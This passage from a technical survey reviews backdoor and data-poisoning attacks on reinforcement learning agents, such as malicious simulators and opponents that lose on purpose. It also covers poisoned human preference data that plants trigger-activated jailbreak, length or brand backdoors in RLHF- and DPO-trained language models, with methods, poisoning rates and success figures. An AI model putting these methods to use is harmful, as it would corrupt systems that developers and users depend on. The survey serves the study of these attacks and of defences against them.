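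Falsely labeling the agent's action solves the earlier problem of getting an agent to end an episode when continuing is worth 99. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can add at most 1 for ending the episode, so the agent prefers to continue. Forcing the agent to end the episode during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker would, doesn't help because the episode really ends and the agent gets none of the later rewards. With a false label, the agent continues, but the training data records that it chose to end the episode. Ending the episode then appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100, against 99 for continuing, so the agent learns to end the episode when it sees the trigger.

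The attacker trains a separate network to estimate how good each recorded action was, and prefers to poison steps where the action was much better or much worse than average. The attacker relabels the good actions as the target action and gives them the highest reward seen so far. The bad actions keep their own labels and get the lowest reward, so in triggered states everything except the target action looks like a mistake. For an idealized version of the attack, Rathbun and colleagues prove that the target action is always the best choice in a triggered state and that the best behaviour in clean states is the same as in the clean task.

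With all altered rewards inside the normal range, the practical version succeeded 100 percent of the time on five of the seven tasks tested. On CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a computer network, success averaged 93.2 percent. On Highway Merge it averaged 61.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 23 points, even though the attacker poisoned 10 percent of the steps. Without the false labels, success on CAGE-2 stayed below 5 percent.

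A defender can no longer detect this attack from the rewards, but the attacker still needs write access to the victim's stored training data. The false records can also contradict how the task works. If the simulator is deterministic, a defender could replay the recorded actions and notice that they lead to states other than the recorded ones.

### Changing only what the agent sees

Foley, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, left both rewards and actions alone and made tiny changes to the images an agent learns from. They used gradient alignment, a technique from supervised learning. A gradient tells the training algorithm how to adjust the network's weights. The attacker calculates two of them: $g_{\text{train}}$, which the victim will use for its next update, and $g_{\text{adv}}$, which would teach the network to take the target action in a state of the attacker's choice.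 The attacker then adjusts the pixels in the training images to minimize

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{adv}} \rVert}.$$

This quantity is 1 when the two gradients are perpendicular and 0 when they point the same way. The closer it gets to 0, the more the ordinary update also pushes the victim toward the target action. The state the attacker chose doesn't need to appear in training.

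In one experiment on Breakout, Foley and colleagues used a faint watermark over a quarter of the screen as the trigger. They altered 5 percent of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When the watermark was present, the agents chose the target action with 97 to 99.5 percent probability. The attack was harder on Seaquest, which has 18 possible actions. The researchers altered 25 percent of the images to control the agent's choice in a single state, and the probability of the target action ranged from 66 to 93 percent. The agent's ordinary score fell by 44 to 50 percent for three of the four target actions. It didn't fall for the fourth, which was nearly the same as the move clean agents preferred.

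To be this subtle, the attacker must read the victim's weights throughout training. PPO learns from fresh experience and then discards it, so the attacker must calculate new poison for the current weights each time. When Foley and colleagues instead used the gradients of a separately trained agent, the attack on Breakout failed completely, even though they altered all of the training images.

They worked only with agents that gather their own experience. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, which an attacker can poison before training starts. BAFFLE, which Li and colleagues name as a notable example, poisons a small part of such a dataset, but its attacker changes rewards as well as observations.

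### A simulator that never touches rewards

The attacks so far all require access to the victim's training process or data. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues consider an attacker who only has to get the victim to use a particular simulator. Popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo take an action and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change the rewards, and doesn't know what task the agent is learning.

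The Daze attack relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and returns the same state without the trigger, so the agent can continue normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps.

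Suppose the agent's usual choice in some state is worth 10, while a spell of random actions is worth 6. The agent loses almost nothing by taking the target action, because it gets its usual choice back on the next step. If it ignores the trigger, its actions become random and it loses about 4. It therefore learns to obey the trigger from the victim's own reward function, whatever the task is. A second marker appears in the observation during the random actions, so that the agent doesn't confuse these steps with ordinary ones.

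Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the original task. The proof assumes that optimal policies never act at random.

In three simulated robot tasks, the trigger appeared in 1 percent of the states, and an attack succeeded if every component of the action was within 0.2 of the target. Daze succeeded 92.4 to 98.5 percent of the time. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions succeeded 0 to 65.5 percent of the time, although they had full control over the rewards. On four Atari games, Daze succeeded at least 97.6 percent of the time with a poisoning rate of 0.3 percent. The random steps affected at most another 0.23 percent of training. In both groups of tasks, the poisoned agents' ordinary returns stayed close to those of clean agents.

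The researchers also moved two poisoned policies from the simulator to real robots. One robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another, but when the trigger was in view, it accelerated and crashed. The other, which was carrying a ball to a table, turned sharply and dropped the ball. The evidence consists of videos and velocity measurements from two runs at the intersection, which is too little to estimate how often the backdoor would work on a physical robot.

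A user would have trouble spotting Daze from the training data. Developers often deliberately vary a simulator's physics or disturb the agent's actions to prepare the policy for the real world, and Daze's random steps could be mistaken for this. Defences that compare suspicious data with clean data don't help, because the malicious simulator supplies the data. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but admit that inspection can miss things.

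### An opponent that loses on purpose

Agents often learn by playing against or alongside policies that someone else has trained. Liu and colleagues show that a downloaded opponent can plant a backdoor just by making legal moves, in an attack called SCAB (supply-chain backdoor). The attacker can influence the victim only through the opponent's play, as a trader can influence other traders through its own orders, and can't read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

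For most of the game, the opponent tries to win. Occasionally it makes a short sequence of ordinary moves that serves as the trigger. A separate network, trained in advance, then infers the victim's actions from changes on the screen. If they match the target sequence, the opponent switches to a second policy that loses as quickly as possible until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise, it returns to normal play. The victim's rewards are all genuine, but it earns more of them after responding to the trigger as the attacker wants.

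Once training is over, any opponent that knows the trigger can use it. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three two-player Atari games, with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports a success rate that peaks above 90 percent and an 80 percent loss of return, with 3 percent of the data corrupted. Each figure needs some context.

The peak of 91.3 percent comes from Boxing, where the victim used PPO and a network with a long-term memory. With a network that received only the last ten frames, success on the same game was 35 percent. The lowest success rate across all twelve combinations was 31.4 percent. Memory helps the attack because the victim receives its reward some time after the action that earned it. Boxing also suits the attack better than Pong because each player's result depends more on the other's actions.

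The victim's return falls sharply only when the opponent uses the trigger often. In the same Boxing set-up, the return fell by 84 percent, from 82.6 to 13.1, when the opponent spent 30 percent of its steps on the trigger. It fell by only 9 percent when the opponent spent 5 percent of its steps on the trigger. The 3 percent figure is the setting for how often the opponent starts the trigger during training, and it excludes the stretches in which the opponent loses on purpose.

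Liu and colleagues describe the victim's training statistics as plausible for a clean run, but some of their results suggest that an owner could notice a difference. Against a Pong opponent that never used the trigger, a victim with the short-memory network scored 18.9 after clean training and 15.3 after poisoned training. At a setting of 5 percent, it scored 12.2.

The opponent also has to track its own rewards and switch between policies, which an ordinary network can't do by itself, so the attacker has to distribute it as a program. A user who loads only network weights into trusted code would not run the part that carries out the attack. For users who do run such programs, SCAB is the clearest answer to the objection about access, because the malicious opponent needs no more access to the victim than an honest one does.

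### Triggers that occur naturally

SCAB's trigger consists of moves that any player might make. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines a trigger as in-distribution if it is a pattern found in observations that belong to $\Omega$, the set of all observations that the environment can produce. In a game, an unusual arrangement of the game's own objects meets this definition, but a coloured patch that never appears in the game does not.

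Ashcraft and Karra trained an agent to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping in lava. The trigger was a pattern of lava squares that the environment could produce by itself. When the agent saw this pattern, it received a reward only for stepping into one of those squares. After training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

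With a natural trigger, the attacker does not have to tamper with the agent's sensors after deployment, and can either arrange the pattern in the world or wait for it to appear. Ashcraft and Karra expect such triggers to be harder to detect because many detection methods look for anomalies. However, their attacker still changes the reward function, so the attack does not reduce the access needed during training.

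Natural triggers also violate the assumption, used in the proofs for SleeperNets, inception and Daze, that triggered states never occur in the clean task. If the trigger pattern is common, the agent will misbehave during ordinary testing and the owner may find the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that rarely occurs.

### A robot with sensors the attacker cannot reach

An attacker may be able to place something in front of a real robot's camera but not affect its other sensors. Huang and colleagues built an attack for this situation and tested it on the TurtleBot3 with a printed floor patch. The three earlier attacks had succeeded in only 21 to 57 percent of trials in the same set-up.

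Huang and colleagues trained the policy to respond to a family of patches instead of a single one. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, produced the patches during training. To imitate what a camera sees in a real room, they also varied the patches' size and brightness and sometimes covered part of a patch. They added patches only to the 5 percent of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these steps affect the policy most.

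The printed patch produced the target behaviour in 83.5 percent of trials on the real robot. Without the patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1 percent of the time, nearly as often as with a clean policy. Replacing the family of patches with one fixed patch reduced the attack's success rate to 43.4 percent, choosing the poisoned steps at random reduced it to 51.6 percent, and leaving out the variations in appearance reduced it to 56.7 percent. Poisoning 15 percent of the steps raised the success rate to 89.4 percent, but the robot reached its goal without the patch only 81.6 percent of the time.

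Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can add visual triggers to a small part of the training data but can't change the reward function. However, their algorithm requires control of the training procedure, because it starts from a trained clean policy and follows each ordinary update with an extra one that pushes the policy directly toward the target behaviour on triggered images. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can work when the attacker controls only the camera during use, but it doesn't establish that someone could plant the backdoor by altering training images alone.

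### Where data poisoning ends

A backdoor can also enter through the software that handles the training data. Vyas and colleagues modified a rollout buffer, the component that stores the agent's experience until the next update, so that it alters observations and rewards as they pass through. This counts as data poisoning, even though the attacker only has to publish a corrupted library and never sees the victim's project. Retraining the agent from scratch doesn't help if the developer uses the same library. On six Atari games, the attack's success rate ranged from 23.5 to 100 percent.

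Vyas and colleagues also edited the weights of finished policies so that a chain of neurons responds to the trigger and drives the target action. This attack needs no training data or training run, so it is not data poisoning. It was also more reliable, with a success rate of at least 99 percent on all six games. An attacker who can intercept a policy before its owner downloads it has little reason to poison its training. Checking where a file came from protects against such tampering, but not against a policy that its publisher trained on poisoned data.

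### When reward poisoning is possible at all

The experiments above show that particular attacks work on particular tasks. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask which tasks an attacker can poison with limited changes to the rewards alone. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(s,a)$, called features, describes each combination of state $s$ and action $a$. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, and the transition probabilities are linear in them.

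The attacker changes rewards to make the learner follow a complete target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in nearly all episodes while the average amount of reward change per episode shrinks toward zero as the number of episodes grows.

To test for this, they look for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that make the target policy look as good as possible:

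$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^* = \max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s), \\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta, \\
& \lVert\theta^\dagger\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first two conditions apply to every state that the target policy can reach, and each step of an episode has its own weights. The first condition requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least $\varepsilon$. The second keeps the rewards for the target actions unchanged, so the attacker stops changing rewards once the learner follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false weights. The task is attackable if and only if $\varepsilon^* > 0$.

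A robot choosing once between two speeds illustrates why some tasks aren't attackable. Suppose its reward is 0.8 times its speed, so it earns 0.8 at speed 1 and 0.4 at speed 0.5, and the attacker wants it to choose the slower speed. The second condition requires $0.5\,\theta^\dagger = 0.4$, so $\theta^\dagger$ must equal 0.8, the true weight. The predicted reward is then still 0.4 higher for the faster speed, so $\varepsilon^* = -0.4$ and the attack fails the test. Each time the robot moves slowly and receives its true reward, it learns again that going faster would earn a higher reward, so the attacker has to keep interfering.

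If each speed had its own feature instead, the attacker could lower the reward for the fast speed to 0 without affecting the reward for the slow speed. The slow speed's reward would then be higher by 0.4, and the task would be attackable. A learner that generalizes from one action to another is harder to mislead about just one of them.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. The victim learned the target behaviour in 97 to 100 percent of cases where the condition predicted that an attack would work, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases where it predicted failure. The approximations varied between training runs, so the same task could be attackable in one run and resistant in another. The result therefore depends on how the learner represents the task, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the original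 task if that task isn't linear.

A defender with a good linear model of a task could calculate $\varepsilon^*$ for the policies that would do the most harm. If it is positive, an attacker can succeed with changes that become rarer or smaller over time. Otherwise, the attacker has to keep changing rewards throughout training, which gives an audit more to find. Limits on individual rewards can also help. According to the same theory, if the cap on how far the attacker can change each reward is below a certain threshold, the attack can't succeed with small total changes.

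A resistant task may still be vulnerable to backdoors. The theorem concerns an attacker who changes only rewards and wants to replace the whole policy. A backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the observation, which can give the triggered states their own features and remove the link that protected the robot in the example. Inception gets around a cap on rewards by falsifying actions, and Daze doesn't alter rewards.

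### Access and results compared

The success rates in this table come from different tasks and use different definitions of success, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needs during training | Poisoning rate | Environments | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL, Cui and colleagues | Change observations, rewards and actions; own simulator | 0.002–0.003% | 4 Atari games | 100% |
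| Inception, Rathbun and colleagues | Rewrite stored observations, actions and rewards | 0.1–10% | 7 simulated tasks | 61.6–100% |
| Gradient alignment, Foley and colleagues | Read the weights; change images slightly | 5% | Breakout, with watermark | 97–99.5% |
| Daze, Rathbun and colleagues | Supply the simulator | 0.3–1%, plus random steps | 4 Atari games, 3 robot simulations | 92.4–99.9% |
| SCAB, Liu and colleagues | Supply the opponent | 3% trigger setting | 3 two-player Atari games | 31.4–91.3% |
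| Natural trigger, Ashcraft and Karra | Change the reward function and arrange the environment | Pattern active in all training environments | Lava grid | 94% |
| Floor patch, Huang and colleagues | Change images and add policy updates | 5% | Real TurtleBot3, PPO | 83.5% |

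## Poisoned human preferences

A paid annotator or the publisher of a preference dataset can attack a language model without access to the machines that train it. The attacker marks the worse answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. In RLHF, these labels must first change the reward model, which must then change the policy. Researchers have found it much easier to change the reward model than to change the policy through it.

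### What a flipped label does to the reward model

Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the annotator preferred and the answer $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

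$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a gap of 3 means that about 95 percent choose the first. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

When an attacker flips a label, $y_w$ and $y_l$ trade places, and the same loss pushes the gap in the opposite direction. Suppose that honest annotators always prefer one kind of answer to another, and that the attacker flips a share $f$ of the labels. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of the better kind, the average loss is

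$$-(1-f)\log\sigma(\Delta) - f\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{1-f}{f}$.

With 4 percent of ordinary pairs flipped, the gap settles at ln(0.96/0.04) = 3.18. Without the flips, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so the attack shrinks the gap but doesn't change its sign. At 3.18, each flipped pair pulls the gap down with a strength of 0.96, and each honest pair pulls it up with a strength of 0.04. These balance because there are 24 times as many honest pairs.

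Scattered flips have even less effect when people already disagree. If a quarter of honest labels favour the other answer, the gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and flipping a random 4 percent of all labels reduces it only to 0.99.

When the attacker uses a trigger phrase, flipped pairs need to outnumber honest ones only among the pairs that contain the phrase, which may be a tiny part of the dataset. If the phrase occurs only in flipped pairs, the reward model can reduce its loss on them by reversing the gap between the two responses' scores whenever the phrase is present, without increasing its loss on other pairs. But if 60 honest pairs and 40 flipped pairs contain the phrase, the gap stays at ln(60/40) = 0.41 in favor of the response that the honest labels prefer. This calculation assumes that the reward model has seen enough examples to treat the phrase as a separate case.

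### Why the policy may not follow

In the second step, an algorithm such as PPO searches for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and positive otherwise. Training penalizes the divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that without this penalty the model tends to collapse into nonsensical text.

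The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and insert it into the objective. For each prompt, what remains is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

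Suppose the starting model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million tries, and a poisoned reward model scores that answer 3 points above all the others. The odds of the harmful answer under the best policy are $10^{-6} \times e^{3/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$ they are about 3.3 to 1, so the backdoor works most of the time. With the same reward model at $\beta = 0.5$, they are 0.0004 to 1, so the backdoor almost never works.

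PPO may also fail to find the best policy because it learns only from answers it samples. In a run with 2,000 triggered prompts and one sampled answer to each, an answer with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.2 percent chance of appearing. If it never appears, the reward model cannot score it. An answer that the starting model gives 1 percent of the time would appear about 20 times, and PPO could start to reinforce it. The poison is therefore most dangerous when it rewards something the model already does occasionally.

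### A backdoor for any harmful request

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured both steps. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to them, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. They call the backdoor universal because the trigger should work with any harmful request, including those on topics absent from the poisoned data. To simulate the attack, they altered a random share of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

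The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of pairs poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than the safe one when the trigger was present. If the trigger had completely reversed the 7B model's preferences, its accuracy would have fallen from 73.3 percent to 26.7 percent, and poisoning 5 percent of the data came close to that. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so the results of an ordinary test would look normal.

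The policy was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, collected answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model. For both model sizes, the backdoor emerged only when they had poisoned 5 percent of the data, and it was stronger at 10 percent. At 4 percent, the 7B reward model was almost fully reversed, with an accuracy of 30.4 percent, but the policy still had no universal backdoor. More poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed scores and gives PPO more triggered prompts to train on.

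A poisoning rate of 3 percent was enough with either of two changes. Running PPO for two passes over the data instead of one produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than at 5 percent. Poisoning only conversations about murder produced a backdoor that worked on that topic but generalized poorly to others.

PPO reused the prompts from the reward model's training data, including the triggers, which gave the attacker an important advantage. If a developer wrote fresh prompts for PPO, the policy would never see the trigger at this stage, so the reversed scores would not affect its training. For convenience, Rando and Tramèr also left the poisoned answers in the SFT data, but they report that the attack works with clean SFT data too. SFT on the poisoned data without PPO produced no universal backdoor, which suggests that reinforcement learning is what spreads the behaviour to new topics.

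### Longer answers and favoured brands

Wang and colleagues tried to make answers longer, which costs users more because providers usually charge by the token. Their attacker flips preference labels without altering the prompts. The attacker starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose two answers get nearly equal safety scores from a clean reward model, and flips the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. Flipping near-ties does less damage to the model's safety, and the large differences in length teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

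In one experiment, researchers flipped selected labels, 5 percent of the total, in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons and trained a 7B Llama model with PPO. Its answers were longer than the clean model's on 73.1 percent of test prompts, compared with 57.1 percent when the researchers flipped random pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. The average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent with selected flips and to 13.7 percent with random ones.

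In a second experiment, the researchers flipped only pairs in which the question began with a common question word, which served as the trigger. The poisoned model's answers to these questions were on average 24 percent longer than the clean model's, and its answers to other questions were 14 percent longer. On those other questions, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 44.3 percent of test pairs, up only slightly from 43.6 percent. PPO apparently extended the effect beyond the trigger, which makes the backdoor less stealthy than a test of the reward model would suggest.

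In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new pairs to a dataset instead of flipping existing labels. In most of these pairs, the preferred answer mentioned a chosen company, group or organization favorably or unfavorably. This is poisoning without a backdoor, since the attacker wants the mention in every answer and so uses no trigger. They tested six names, each with a positive and a negative slant, on two public datasets. The added pairs came to 1 percent of the larger dataset and 4.6 percent of the smaller one.

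They used best-of-N training instead of PPO. In this method, the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on those picks. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions it sought increased over three rounds and reached at least 10 percent of the test prompts. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that sought positive mentions, the model praised the target in answer to at least 95 percent of the prompts, which an owner would notice immediately. Negative mentions were harder to induce.

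These experiments also support the argument about sampling. Baumgärtner and colleagues also put poisoned answers into the SFT data, which gave the starting model some tendency to mention the target before reinforcement learning began. Every attack succeeded if the model made the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3 percent of its answers after SFT. At that rate, 32 independent tries contain at least one such mention about 82 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent of the time at a rate of 0.1 percent. The researchers concluded that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with names that the clean model already mentions often. They recommend taking the SFT and reward model data from different sources.

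### Attacks on direct preference optimization

The derivation of DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss makes $Z(x)$ cancel and leaves

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

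Because DPO doesn't sample answers from the model during training, an attacker doesn't need the model to produce a harmful answer by chance. A harmful answer in the dataset can influence the model even if the model would never have written it.

Models vary widely in their susceptibility to poisoned preferences. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 open models with DPO after a clean SFT stage. In 3 percent of the preference pairs, they added a trigger to the prompt and rewrote the preferred answer to mention a brand or a political topic. They measured the attack's success as the increase, relative to a clean model, in the share of triggered answers that contained the mention. Averaged over four targets, this increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for a 9B Yi model to 81.9 points for a 14B Qwen model. Larger models were not consistently less susceptible. In the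 Llama 2 family, the increase was 66.9 points for the 7B model and 12.0 points for the 13B model, but in the Qwen 2.5 family it was 31.0 points for the 7B model and 78.3 points for the 14B model.

Fu and colleagues also found that a backdoor can respond to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this effect to try to make a model comply with violent requests from angry users, however they express their anger. To choose representative triggers, they converted each of 4,700 machine-written angry sentences into a list of numbers, grouped similar sentences and took the most central one from each group. They attached these triggers to violent requests and flipped the preference labels. They also used the poisoned pairs in the SFT stage.

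With 1 percent of the data poisoned, an 8B Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 71.7 percent of violent requests that came with an angry sentence it had not seen in training. With 10 percent poisoned, it did so for 85.6 percent. Only part of this effect came from the model learning to respond to anger. When Dutta and colleagues poisoned the model with a single rare word instead, the same angry requests still drew harmful answers 47.8 and 51.2 percent of the time at the two poisoning rates. Poisoning with randomly chosen angry sentences gave 62.4 and 63.4 percent, so selecting the sentences carefully added 9 points at the lower rate and 22 at the higher one. The model poisoned with the selected sentences also answered 24 to 28 percent of ordinary inputs harmfully, so the attack was poorly hidden for a model trained to be safe.

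A model can also learn the poisoned preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on two models after clean SFT, with 10 percent of the preference pairs poisoned. The trigger was any prompt about AI, and the planted answers expressed an unsolicited negative view of AI.

| | Pythia 2.8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
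|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the planted answer is the more probable one | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1.3% → 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that draw a negative answer | 1% → 30% | 1% → 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two rows arises because the DPO loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the planted answer has a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer ten in a million. If training cuts the rejected answer's probability to one in a billion and leaves the planted answer's unchanged, the planted answer becomes a thousand times more probable than the rejected one, but the model will still almost never write it. SFT instead raises the probability of the planted answer itself. In the same study, SFT attacks succeeded on 82 to 100 percent of triggered inputs, though on different tasks.

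The first row also uses pairs that the model trained on, while the second uses new prompts, so part of the gap may be ordinary memorization. Each figure comes from a single training run. The result is still a reason for caution when checking a model by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, because that test would have shown an almost perfect backdoor in both models.

### Choosing which labels to flip

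An attacker with few labels to spend has to choose them well. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the theory of this choice for DPO. They assume a log-linear policy, in which a list of features $\psi(x,y)$ describes each answer and the logarithm of its probability is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. In their setting, flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by

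$$\pm\,\beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which doesn't depend on the current weights. The earlier example with a gap of 3.18 shows why. An honest pair pulled one way with a strength of 0.04 and a flipped pair pulled the other way with 0.96. The two strengths add up to 1 at any gap, so a flip always changes the total pull by the same amount.

Flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed, known vector, and the attacker looks for the smallest set of flips whose shifts add up to the one required by the target policy. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, the attacker must flip at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/2\beta$ labels. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, that is 50 labels. For some datasets, the theory also rules out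 every set of a given size, because the available shifts are too small or point in too many different directions.

Their tests on real comparisons used only 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. The researchers chose the flips first and used the resulting policy as the target, so a solution always existed. When they compared their two search methods on the 50 pairs, both recovered the hidden flips exactly. This shows that an attacker could find a good set of flips efficiently, but not how often one exists for a policy that an attacker would want. The targets had no trigger, and the policies were much simpler than a language model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* presents versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flips.

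Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested on full language models whether choosing which preference pairs to poison strengthens an attack. Their attacker first trains a clean DPO model on the whole dataset, then adds a trigger and flips the label in the pairs where this model scores the preferred answer furthest above the rejected one. Flipping these pairs produces the largest training updates. The experiments used the same dataset as Rando and Tramèr, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to triggered prompts from 1 to 5.

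After five passes over the data, a 7B Llama 2 model scored about the same with 0.5 percent selected poison (3.42) as with 4 percent random poison (3.43). With 0.5 percent random poison, it scored 2.26. The advantage of selection was much smaller after two passes, when the model scored 2.09 with 0.5 percent selected poison and 1.99 with the same amount of random poison. *DPOison-VL*, which presents a 2026 attack on models that process images as well as text, also selects pairs by their estimated effect on training.

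### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues say that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, because poisoning 0.5 percent of the data was enough for DPO while PPO required at least 4 percent. But they took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves, and they compared selected poison for DPO with random poison for PPO. With random poison, DPO needed 4 to 5 percent, close to the 5 percent that Rando and Tramèr found for PPO. When Rando and Tramèr selected the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, the reward model was about as easy to poison as with random pairs, so selection may help more against DPO. Neither study tried the same selection method on both algorithms.

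Dutta and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same model, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer to violent requests containing the trigger.

| Trigger and poisoning rate | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One rare word, 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| One rare word, 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Selected angry sentences, tested on new ones, 1% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
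| Selected angry sentences, tested on new ones, 10% | 76.0% | 69.2% |

DPO was more vulnerable in three of the four comparisons, by 4 to 7 points, and slightly less vulnerable in the other. This difference is much smaller than the eightfold one claimed by Pathmanathan and colleagues. Poisoned SFT data may have narrowed it, because the main obstacle to poisoning PPO is gone when the starting model already produces some harmful answers. If the sampling argument is right, PPO should have a larger advantage with clean SFT data, but these experiments didn't test that case.

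The settings within each algorithm may matter as much as the choice between them. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO became more vulnerable with more passes over the data and with a lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point. The formula for the best policy predicts the same effect of $\beta$ for PPO. The bound by Yang and colleagues seems to imply the opposite, since a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. But their version of DPO adds a penalty that keeps the weights near the starting model, and weaker flips are less able to overcome this penalty.

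### How many labels could an attacker control?

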